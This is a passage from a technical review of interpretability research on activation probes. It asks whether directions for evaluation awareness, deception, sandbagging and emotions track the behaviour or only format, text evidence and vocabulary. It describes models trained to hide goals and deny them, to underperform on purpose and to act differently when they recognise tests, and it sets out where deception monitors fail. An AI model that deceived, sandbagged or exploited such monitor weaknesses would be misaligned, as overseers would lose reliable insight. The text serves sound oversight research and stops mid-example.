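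Retraining can also give misleading results. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to stop their model from bringing up ethical frameworks, but that run had barely turned the model into an assistant. When a filter fails to remove a habit, the removed texts may still have helped teach it, because another group of examples can be enough to teach the same habit.

Successful filtering shows that the removed group mattered, but not which of its properties did. The pairs at the top of Goodfire's ranking combine compliance, crude subject matter and, often, detailed formatting instructions. The model may have learned to treat formatting instructions as a reason to comply, or it may have become more compliant in general and kept refusing only the plainest requests. Removing only the compliant pairs with formatting instructions, and then an equal number without them, would help distinguish these explanations.

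Swapping the labels is harder to interpret because it both removes examples of compliance and adds examples of refusal. Goodfire takes the larger drop as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled, but thousands of new refusals could reduce harmful replies even if the original labels were reasonable.

A successful filter also doesn't show that the direction tracks harmful compliance. A simple control would be to remove 30,000 pairs in which only the rejected reply contains a stock refusal phrase, then retrain. If that worked equally well, the 63% drop would not be evidence that the direction measures more than refusal wording.

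## Does the direction follow the behaviour or the prompt format?

If every text with a behaviour shares a layout that the other texts lack, adding more such texts can't show whether a direction tracks the behaviour or the layout. A crossed design separates the two by including texts with and without the behaviour in each layout. The best worked example comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. We learn less from safety tests if a model behaves better whenever it recognises one. The model may not mention in its output that it has recognised a test, so researchers look for this recognition in its activations.

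### Tests have their own layout

Benchmark questions differ from ordinary requests in format as well as purpose, since they tend to list answer options, use a neutral tone and end with "Answer:". Several studies score their directions on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them synthetic multiple-choice questions and half real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from these prompts, without any activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" counted towards a test, while "write", "message" and "me" counted towards an ordinary request. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so a length check would have missed most of the difference.

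Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used the same 400 prompts to argue that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between tests and real use. They built their preferred direction from pairs of opposite answers to questions about whether the model is in a test. It reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. It also did well on other benchmarks and collections of user requests.

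These baselines are useful, but each covers only one surface property. Good results on other benchmarks don't rule out a format direction either, because many benchmarks share a layout and a format direction would transfer between them too. Noël's word-count classifier was trained on the labels of the 400 prompts and the direction was not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The classifier shows only that surface cues are enough to separate the two halves. Nguyen and colleagues' examples suggest that the direction used some of these cues. Test prompts often had more structure, and the direction misclassified some users' maths questions as tests.

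### Crossing format with purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a two-by-two dataset to separate format from purpose:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

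The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova corrected for this difference with histogram matching, which divides the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and draws a matching number of ShareGPT messages from each. Each set then had 1,076 prompts, with nearly the same distribution of lengths.

DeepSeek-V3 produced the rewritten requests. It sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, then turned the suitable ones into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Its instructions were to keep the task and not mention a test. Some rewrites accidentally included an answer, for instance in a filled-in "Answer:" field, and these leaks hid part of the format effect. A probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the leaks, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

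The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the prompt's last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark tests and conversational requests, where format and purpose always matched. The paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of each set that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Requests in benchmark format | Conversational requests |
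|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

We can summarise each row with two averages. The effect of purpose is the average difference between tests and requests in the same format, which is ½[(98.8 − 94.5) + (0 − 0)], or about 2 percentage points, for the standard probe. The effect of format is the average difference between formats for the same purpose, which is ½[(98.8 − 0) + (94.5 − 0)], or about 97 points, for the same probe. For the paired probe, the effect of purpose is about 96 points and the effect of format is about 3.

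So the standard probe detected almost nothing but format, and the other layers Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31, gave nearly the same result. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the conversational requests in formal academic language but left them free-form, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests, so tone doesn't explain the result.

### Purpose or dataset?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the concept of evaluation. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against the standard probe, because the paired probe's test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise each set individually instead.

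A linear probe can easily separate groups of prompts because activations have thousands of dimensions. If the average activations of four sets of prompts don't lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate those averages under any grouping. A probe might therefore do just as well on a meaningless grouping, such as benchmark tests and conversational requests against the other two sets. Training a probe on that grouping would give a baseline for judging the paired probe's accuracy.

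The sets also differ in ways unrelated to purpose. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the benchmark-format requests but not the benchmark questions, so a probe could separate the two by authorship. Length matching covered only the two sets that the standard probe used. The MuTual turns are shorter than the rest, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions.

The 100% result for conversational tests is also suspicious. These prompts are only the first turns of dialogues, and a first turn may contain no sign that it comes from a test. Devbunova describes the set as an approximation. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. A general test detector should probably have classified some of them as tests, but many could pass for real harmful requests, so this result doesn't prove that the probe learned dataset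 identity.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a more direct sign that activations can reveal which dataset a prompt comes from. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, on Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. One feature had an average activation of 12.3 on Devbunova's benchmark tests and below 2 on every other set, including the conversational tests. This feature can't represent format or purpose in general, but it would help a probe tell real benchmark questions from rewritten requests.

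A better test would train a probe on the two sets in benchmark format and apply it to the two conversational sets. The probe should still work if it learned to detect a prompt's purpose, but if it learned to tell MMLU questions from DeepSeek's rewrites, we have no reason to expect it to separate MuTual from ShareGPT. Having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the benchmark questions too would remove the difference in authorship.

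Nayan and colleagues came close to such a test by building directions from separate contrastive prompts and applying them to Devbunova's data. In ten Gemma models, the best layer gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, but the averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from picking the best layer after seeing the results.

The mix of prompts can also raise a pooled AUROC. Let a be the share of tests in benchmark format and b the share of ordinary requests in that format. A score that depends only on format then has

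AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

The AUROC is 0.5 with balanced sets, but it rises to 0.6 when a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, even though the score contains no information about purpose. Nayan and colleagues note that the mix is unbalanced in their data. Computing the AUROC separately within each format would avoid the problem.

They also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test, and the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed data, while the paired probe was near-perfect. The model's activations may contain information about purpose that it doesn't use in its answers, but dataset identity explains the gap at least as well.

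### Matched pairs with unmatched tests

Several 2026 studies control format in the texts they derive the direction from, but not in the texts they score it on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of short statements such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The statements in a pair have nearly the same form, so the direction should contain little of the multiple-choice layout. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, though it fell below chance at some other layers.

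The direction was scored on real chats from WildChat and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. These differ in layout as well as purpose, so a direction with even a slight link to layout could help to separate them. The scores were also only weakly related to whether the models mentioned a test. Across individual prompts, their correlation with a judge's rating of this stayed below 0.19, about the same as for random directions.

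Nayan and colleagues' evidence that the representation doesn't depend on format looks stronger, but their classifier could still have relied on layout. They trained a logistic regression on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. The rewrites added the same text, such as an instruction to answer in JSON, to both tests and ordinary requests, so the original difference in layout remained. Noël's word counts show that surface cues are enough to produce an AUROC that high.

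Noël exerted tighter control over the texts used to estimate the direction, pairing each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of describing ordinary use. The same tasks followed every framing, so the tasks' format could not affect the direction. The framings still had a large effect. For one test framing, the correlation between the direction's score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models was +0.94 when ordinary use was described as an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 when it was described as a private everyday chat.

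Differences in prompt framing may explain a disagreement about whether evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does, but Manek (2026) disputed this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Across Manek's 11 models, the best AUROC ranged from 0.586 to 0.873 with no simple trend, and it fell with size in the Gemma 2 family. Both published correlations lie within the range that Noël produced by changing only the framings.

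Noël also tested how well a direction with no consistent content would score. Starting from Manek's pairs of activations aᵢ and bᵢ, Noël randomly reversed some of the differences before averaging:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1

The reversals cancel whatever the pairs have in common, including any distinction between tests and ordinary use. Noël scored the scrambled directions as Manek had, by taking the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5. In four Qwen2.5 models, with two prompt formats, their distance from 0.5 was 70% to 116% of the published distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published AUROC was 0.690, while the scrambled directions averaged 0.720 or 0.703, depending on the format. The fair baseline for such a study is therefore well above 0.5.

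### What did the model recognise?

A crossed dataset labels prompts by where they came from, but a model can misclassify an ordinary request as a test. If Llama classified the rewritten requests as tests, the standard probe's 94.5% would accurately reflect that error. Llama would then be using format to recognise tests, so a direction for recognition should respond to format.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model itself to label when it believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training kept the sign but suppressed any discussion of tests in the model's reasoning. When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, it added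 the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, 5.0% on HarmBench and 14.8% on WildChat.

When the system prompt also stated that the model was not in an evaluation, the rate of the sign fell below 1% on every dataset and was 0.1% on MMLU. The questions hadn't changed, so the sign doesn't depend on format alone. Without that statement, the model relied heavily on format, and the sign was most common on benchmarks with structured answers. The training may have encouraged this, because it paired benchmark prompts with the sign and WildChat prompts with its absence. Devbunova's standard probe came from the same confounded contrast.

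Donnelly and colleagues then built probes on the original Qwen model and tested whether they predicted the sign. They computed AUROCs within each of four datasets, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising the dataset. Just before the model began to reason, the four directions from contrasting statements had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. The best of the trained probes reached 0.66. It was trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test, with comparison sentences matched for length and format. It did fairly well on WildChat (0.79) but was near chance on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness.

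One of the four weak directions was estimated from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. Its AUROC was 0.48 on WildChat and 0.93 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark. All the BBH prompts began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. So directions estimated from the same pairs can separate test datasets from chats and still fail to predict which prompts a model recognises as tests, although the two studies used different models.

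Even if a direction is correctly labelled as recognition, the label may be too broad. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* divides the direction into "context probes", for recognising the situation, and "behavior probes", for choosing how to act on it.

### Designing a crossed test

The same approach works for other behaviours. Suppose a researcher wants a sycophancy direction and worries about length. The crossed dataset needs long and short sycophantic replies as well as long and short frank ones. If sycophancy adds a vector S to the average activation and length adds a vector L, the average activations are:

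| | Sycophantic | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Long | m + S + L | m + L |
| Short | m + S | m |

Comparing only long sycophantic replies with short frank ones gives S + L. Subtracting within each row gives S both times, so the researcher can average the two differences. The rows should have equal weight in the average even if they contain different numbers of texts, or some of L can remain in the result. Before averaging, the researcher should also check the cosine similarity between the two differences. If it is low, sycophancy affects long and short replies differently, or something else differs between the sets.

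Before collecting texts, the researcher should list everything that could vary with the behaviour. Crossing the behaviour with everything on the list is rarely possible, because even with two versions of each, the six common confounds (eliciting prompt, format, length, topic, authorship and word choice) would require 2⁷ = 128 sets of texts. A practical design crosses the behaviour with the one or two confounds most likely to matter, uses the same author throughout, and matches the texts on the rest. The researcher should choose the response format and pooling just as carefully.

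Matching may select unusual texts. Devbunova had to favour long ShareGPT messages, which may not resemble typical requests. Matching also has to cover every comparison the probe could use, including those between the added sets.

The most informative test uses the off-diagonal sets, where the usual pairing of behaviour and confound is reversed. For sycophancy and length, these are short sycophantic replies and long frank ones. A sycophancy direction classifies both sets correctly, whereas a length detector gets both wrong. The test texts should come from sources not used in training, and accuracy should be reported separately for each set, because an overall figure can hide a complete failure on one of them.

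Testing two versions of a confound may not be enough if its details matter. Noël estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in evaluation-awareness scores reflects stable differences between the four Qwen2.5 models. With one pair of framings, the estimate was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Most studies use one pair of framings, but a reliable ranking would need about nine, even if models differ as much as they appear to in the published scores.

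## Does a probe see more than the text says?

Even when format can't explain a direction, a probe may rely on evidence of deception that anyone could spot in the transcript, such as a system prompt instructing the model to lie or a plan to fail a test in its written reasoning. This matters because the main reason to monitor activations is to catch a model whose visible output looks innocent.

### The 2025 deception probes

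Much of the later work responds to Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on two datasets and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first dataset, Instructed-Pairs, contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had done. Each instruction is followed by a factual statement without its last five tokens, so the statement could still end truthfully or falsely. The second, Roleplaying, contains replies to short scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie. In one scenario, an athlete with a swollen ankle tells the coach it feels almost normal.

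In both datasets, the text contains evidence of the deception. In Roleplaying, the scenario states a fact and the reply contradicts it. In Instructed-Pairs, the unfinished statement can't reveal a lie, so the direction has to come from the instruction. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of prompt. Its explanation is that instruction pairs capture deceptive intent rather than specific content, but the figure would also fit probes that detect what the instruction asked for.

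The tests used more realistic situations. In some, the model acted as a trader and could hide its use of inside information. In others, it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

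These tests can't show that the probe detects more than the text shows, because another model assigned the labels by reading that text. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), which reused the datasets, reports that GPT-4o labelled each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

The share of lies caught may also be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the reported figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code computed the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average score. After they corrected this, the share caught on the Roleplaying data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs.

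Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the same probes on replies that deceive nobody. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies in which the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a lie as an actor rehearsing a scene. The sarcasm result counts against the claim that the probes detect intent to deceive, but a probe that detects statements the model represents as false might reasonably flag sarcasm too.

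When the model paraphrased or translated a lie from fiction, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of replies. They don't respond to every lie in the text, and the framing seems to matter a great deal. The training set matters as well. For replies in the voice of a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the Roleplaying probe flagged 96% and the Instructed-Pairs probe flagged 4%.

### Removing the evidence from the text

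Boxo and colleagues, in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias before and after filtering out text that reveals the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. Researchers routinely filter out such text when they test text-only monitors, because a monitor that can read the instruction to sandbag can easily detect sandbagging. Filtering lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

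As with eliciting prompts, leaving an instruction's tokens out of the averaged activations doesn't remove its influence on later tokens. Deleting the instruction before replaying the transcript can make a deliberate wrong answer look like an honest mistake. Neither method recreates the activations of a model that sandbags for reasons it never writes down.

Boxo and colleagues trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, close to guessing, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered transcripts. The bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74. The simplest explanation is that the probes had depended on the text.

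Alternatively, the trained models may have had no deception to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model trained to behave deceptively may have learned only a conditioned reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to be deceptive or secretive, and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a sandbagging model has only learned to give wrong answers to certain questions, even a perfect deception probe would find no deception in it.

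Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. For example, one model's reasoning states that the user is female, but its answers say it has no information about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

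| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its ranking still contained some information about lying, but the threshold, set on unrelated chats, no longer suited these models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This comparison favours the language model because the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the belief.

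*The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar test with single words. Removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so the probes still separated malicious from harmless requests very well, but in the wrong order. The edits must therefore have left or created some other difference between the two groups.

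### Monitors with and without activations

The natural comparison for a probe is a monitor that reads the same transcript. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, compares monitors with and without access to a probe's output for each token. Any improvement comes from the probe, and they found it "weak but encouraging" for existing deception probes.

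Another useful baseline is a probe on a different model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes that detect deception by Gemini agents from the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, which replays the agents' transcripts. GLM has no access to Gemini's activations, so the probes can use only what is in the transcripts. They still reached an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification. A probe can therefore achieve a near-perfect AUROC without access to the deceiving model's internal state. To show that a probe detects more than the text reveals, a researcher could check whether a probe on the deceiving model's own activations outperforms one on the activations of an equally capable model reading the same transcripts.

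In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) present the best results so far for probes. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts the context or a well-known fact. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents doing ordinary tasks. Some of the agents also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did.

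The text monitors could not read the agent's system prompt or reasoning, but the agent's activations can contain information from the system prompt. If the instruction for the side task was there, the probe had indirect access to evidence that the monitors lacked. The comparison also wasn't fair to the strongest commercial models, because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes are good monitors for this kind of agent, but their advantage may come from text that the other monitors couldn't read.

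### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a test in which the visible text can't reveal the lie. They took two models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and asked both about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, their probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Its training data contained contradictions of the context and of well-known facts, not hidden goals, so the probe can't have learned during training which of the two models was lying.

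In each of eight models, they compared the model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms in maths.

Adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the maths model's context raised the probe's AUROC to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not believe it underperforms. But the example puts evidence of the behaviour into the text, so the improvement isn't good evidence that the probe detects a hidden belief.

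Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, so their weak results were probably due in part to their probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers instead of one and much more training data. They also asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, and subtracted the probe's score after one fixed answer from its score after the opposite answer. This cancels whatever the context contributes equally to both scores.

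These results show that a probe can detect something the transcript doesn't contain. But a much simpler measure did about as well. The researchers asked the model the same question and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. Anyone who can record a model's activations can usually get these probabilities too, so they are a good baseline for any claim about hidden knowledge.

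### From one dataset to another

A probe that responds to deception in general should also work on kinds of deception it wasn't trained on. One researcher tested this with three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets, on roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging. The researcher took responses written by a 70-billion-parameter model and ran them through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each smaller model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

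On held-out examples from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on roleplaying did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

Such a reversal can happen even when the direction contains some information about deception. Suppose a probe's score is d + 2f, where d is 1 for deceptive responses and f is 1 for conversational responses. In the training data, the deceptive responses are conversational and the honest ones are not, so they score 3 and 0. In the test data, the styles are swapped, so deceptive responses score 1 and honest ones score 2. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Reversing the sign would restore it to 1, but the researcher needs labelled examples from the new dataset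 to know that the sign is wrong.

The difference in format is a plausible cause, because the roleplaying data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 even in the smallest model, which also suggests that the probes could use surface cues.

The researcher acknowledges that the test did not include the original 70-billion-parameter model, that the small models did not write the responses, and that the test can't show what caused the reversal. One check of the method also fell just short of a threshold set in advance (0.9365 against 0.94).

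The size of the reversal seems to depend on details of the method. For the same transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yoo and Skapars report an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the other test. They used layer 15, whereas the other test used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. Their datasets also contained different numbers of honest and deceptive examples.

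Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a measure that closely tracks how well a probe transfers. Let w_A be the direction of a probe trained on one dataset, w_B the direction of a probe trained on another, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The measure is:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A negative correlation goes with a reversed ranking. But the correlation can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because training the probe w_B requires labels.

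Ying and colleagues also tested transfer to sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to a science or maths question and adopts the one the user prefers. The transcript doesn't contain the model's original answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as facts and logic, had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one, so the activations contain information that separates sycophantic lies from honest answers. This information may not go beyond the text, since a reader who knows the subject could often recognise the wrong answer.

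### Which tokens to average

The researcher ran the earlier pooling test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to try to explain the reversed rankings. After training the probes on roleplaying responses, the researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer, and kept the original label.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
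|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The later correction to the training responses made almost no difference. The gap between the two changes went from 0.400 to 0.395.

The fixed sentence did not make either probe useful, since both AUROCs stayed below 0.5. It also removed the reasoning that had justified the label, so the new responses may contain no sign of deception. In exploratory tests, removing only the formatting tags did not help, so the tags probably don't explain the reversal.

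The researcher lists several limits. The test used one template and one confirmation model, and in earlier tests with whole-response averaging the template had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B. Topic is another possible confound, since the benchmark a question came from was enough on its own to predict the sandbagging label with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each benchmark, but one had only 21 deceptive examples and the other only 29 honest ones.

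### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars tried to improve transfer by restricting what a probe can use. They ran PCA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for the roleplaying data and kept the 100 components with the most variance. They then looked for a small subset of these on which a probe trained on roleplaying would also work on other data.

They first chose components using labels from the test dataset. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on part of the data, then evaluated the resulting probe on the rest. On average, the search stopped after 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. These probes did almost as well as probes trained directly on the test data, so the roleplaying activations do contain directions that transfer, but the ordinary probe gives most weight to other directions.

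A monitor for new kinds of deception can't rely on such labels, so Yoo and Skapars also had GPT-5-mini choose components from the roleplaying data alone. For each component, they showed it the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. It was told to give low ratings for surface cues and habits of wording. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

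| Test data | AUROC with all activations | With the 19 chosen components | With components chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The chosen components closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. In a third dataset, where the trader has to confirm an earlier lie, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. On the two datasets in the table, the 19 chosen components also did much better than the 19 with the most variance, so using fewer components doesn't explain the gain. These results all come from one model and one training dataset.

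This method is a promising way to build a better monitor, but it doesn't help show that a probe detects more than a reader could find in the text. GPT-5-mini described two of the transferable components as a contrast between denying or deflecting and giving specific details, and another as hedged, defensive wording. A human reader could notice all of these. The method selects components that a language model can interpret from examples of text, so it may miss signs of deception that don't show in the wording.

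### Is it enough to detect what the text reveals?

A probe that only picks up evidence from the text can still be worth using because it takes little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe needs only one more dot product per token, while a text monitor has to run another language model on the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe such monitors as needing orders of magnitude more computation than their probes. Cooney and colleagues call this modest use of lie detectors the "weak hope", in which a detector is one of several auditing tools and may respond to something that only correlates with lying.

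This is a good argument for using probes as a first filter, as long as they catch enough deception at an acceptable false-positive rate, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. The probe in *AgentDecept* with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Anthropic also found that prompting a larger model often worked better than a trained lie detector, so a fast first filter may miss lies that a slower check would catch.

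Probes take little compute to run, but that doesn't help with what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope", which is to make high-confidence claims about what a model believes. If a probe relies on evidence in the text, it is most likely to fail when a model hides its intentions well. Such a probe's score doesn't show whether the model is honest or intends to deceive.

Even a probe that passes the same-denial test can give false reassurance. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users, with the system prompt stating the user's tier. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not believe it has the goal. If so,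 the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would still miss the goal.

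## How much of a direction comes from word statistics?

Most behaviours change a writer's vocabulary. Hostile replies contain insults, and stories about frightened characters use words like "run", "sweat" and "whisper". A direction can separate such texts by tracking which words occur, even if it doesn't track what the text as a whole means. Emotion vectors, which are directions for emotions such as fear or pride, are a good test case because the researchers who introduced them tried to keep emotion words out of the texts, and others have repeated the method on open models and without a language model.

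### The recipe for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the recipe in April 2026 in a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the story had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point a story has usually established its emotion.

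The vector for an emotion is the average over its own stories, μₑ, minus an average over other stories. Some descriptions subtract the average over the other 170 emotions and some the average over all 171. With equal numbers of stories this affects only the vector's length:

μₑ − μ(all) = (170/171) × (μₑ − μ(others))

One model wrote every story in the same format, and every emotion appears with every topic, so authorship, format and topic can do little to separate one emotion from another. Word choice is harder to control. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points to the original study's sample story for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that usually occur near it.

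Word choice also enters the vector directly. Each activation is the sum of the token's embedding (its vector before the first layer) and the outputs of all the layers so far, and averaging and subtracting preserve this sum:

w⁽ˡ⁾ = (ē⁺ − ē⁻) + Σₖ (r̄ₖ⁺ − r̄ₖ⁻), for k = 1 to l

Here ē is the average embedding in each set, and r̄ₖ is the average output of layer k. The first bracket depends only on which tokens occur and how often. The outputs of later layers may outweigh or cancel it, but they also depend on the words.

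### Projecting away from neutral text

The last step of the recipe tries to remove what has nothing to do with emotion. The researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, applied PCA to the activations and kept just enough components to explain half of the variance. They then removed those components from every emotion vector. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, write this as

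v′ = (I − UUᵀ)v

The columns of U are the neutral components, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Uᵀv measures how far v extends along each component, UUᵀv is the part of v made up of those components, and subtracting it leaves the rest. This is the ablation formula with several directions at once, applied to the emotion vector instead of to an activation. Cleaning the activation instead would give the same score, because v′ · h = v · (I − UUᵀ)h.

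Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for calmness and one for sentence length, and the calm stories have longer sentences. The raw "calm" vector is v = (2, 3), which has a cosine of 0.55 with the calmness axis. If the neutral dialogues vary mainly in sentence length, U has the single column u = (0, 1). Then v · u = 3 and

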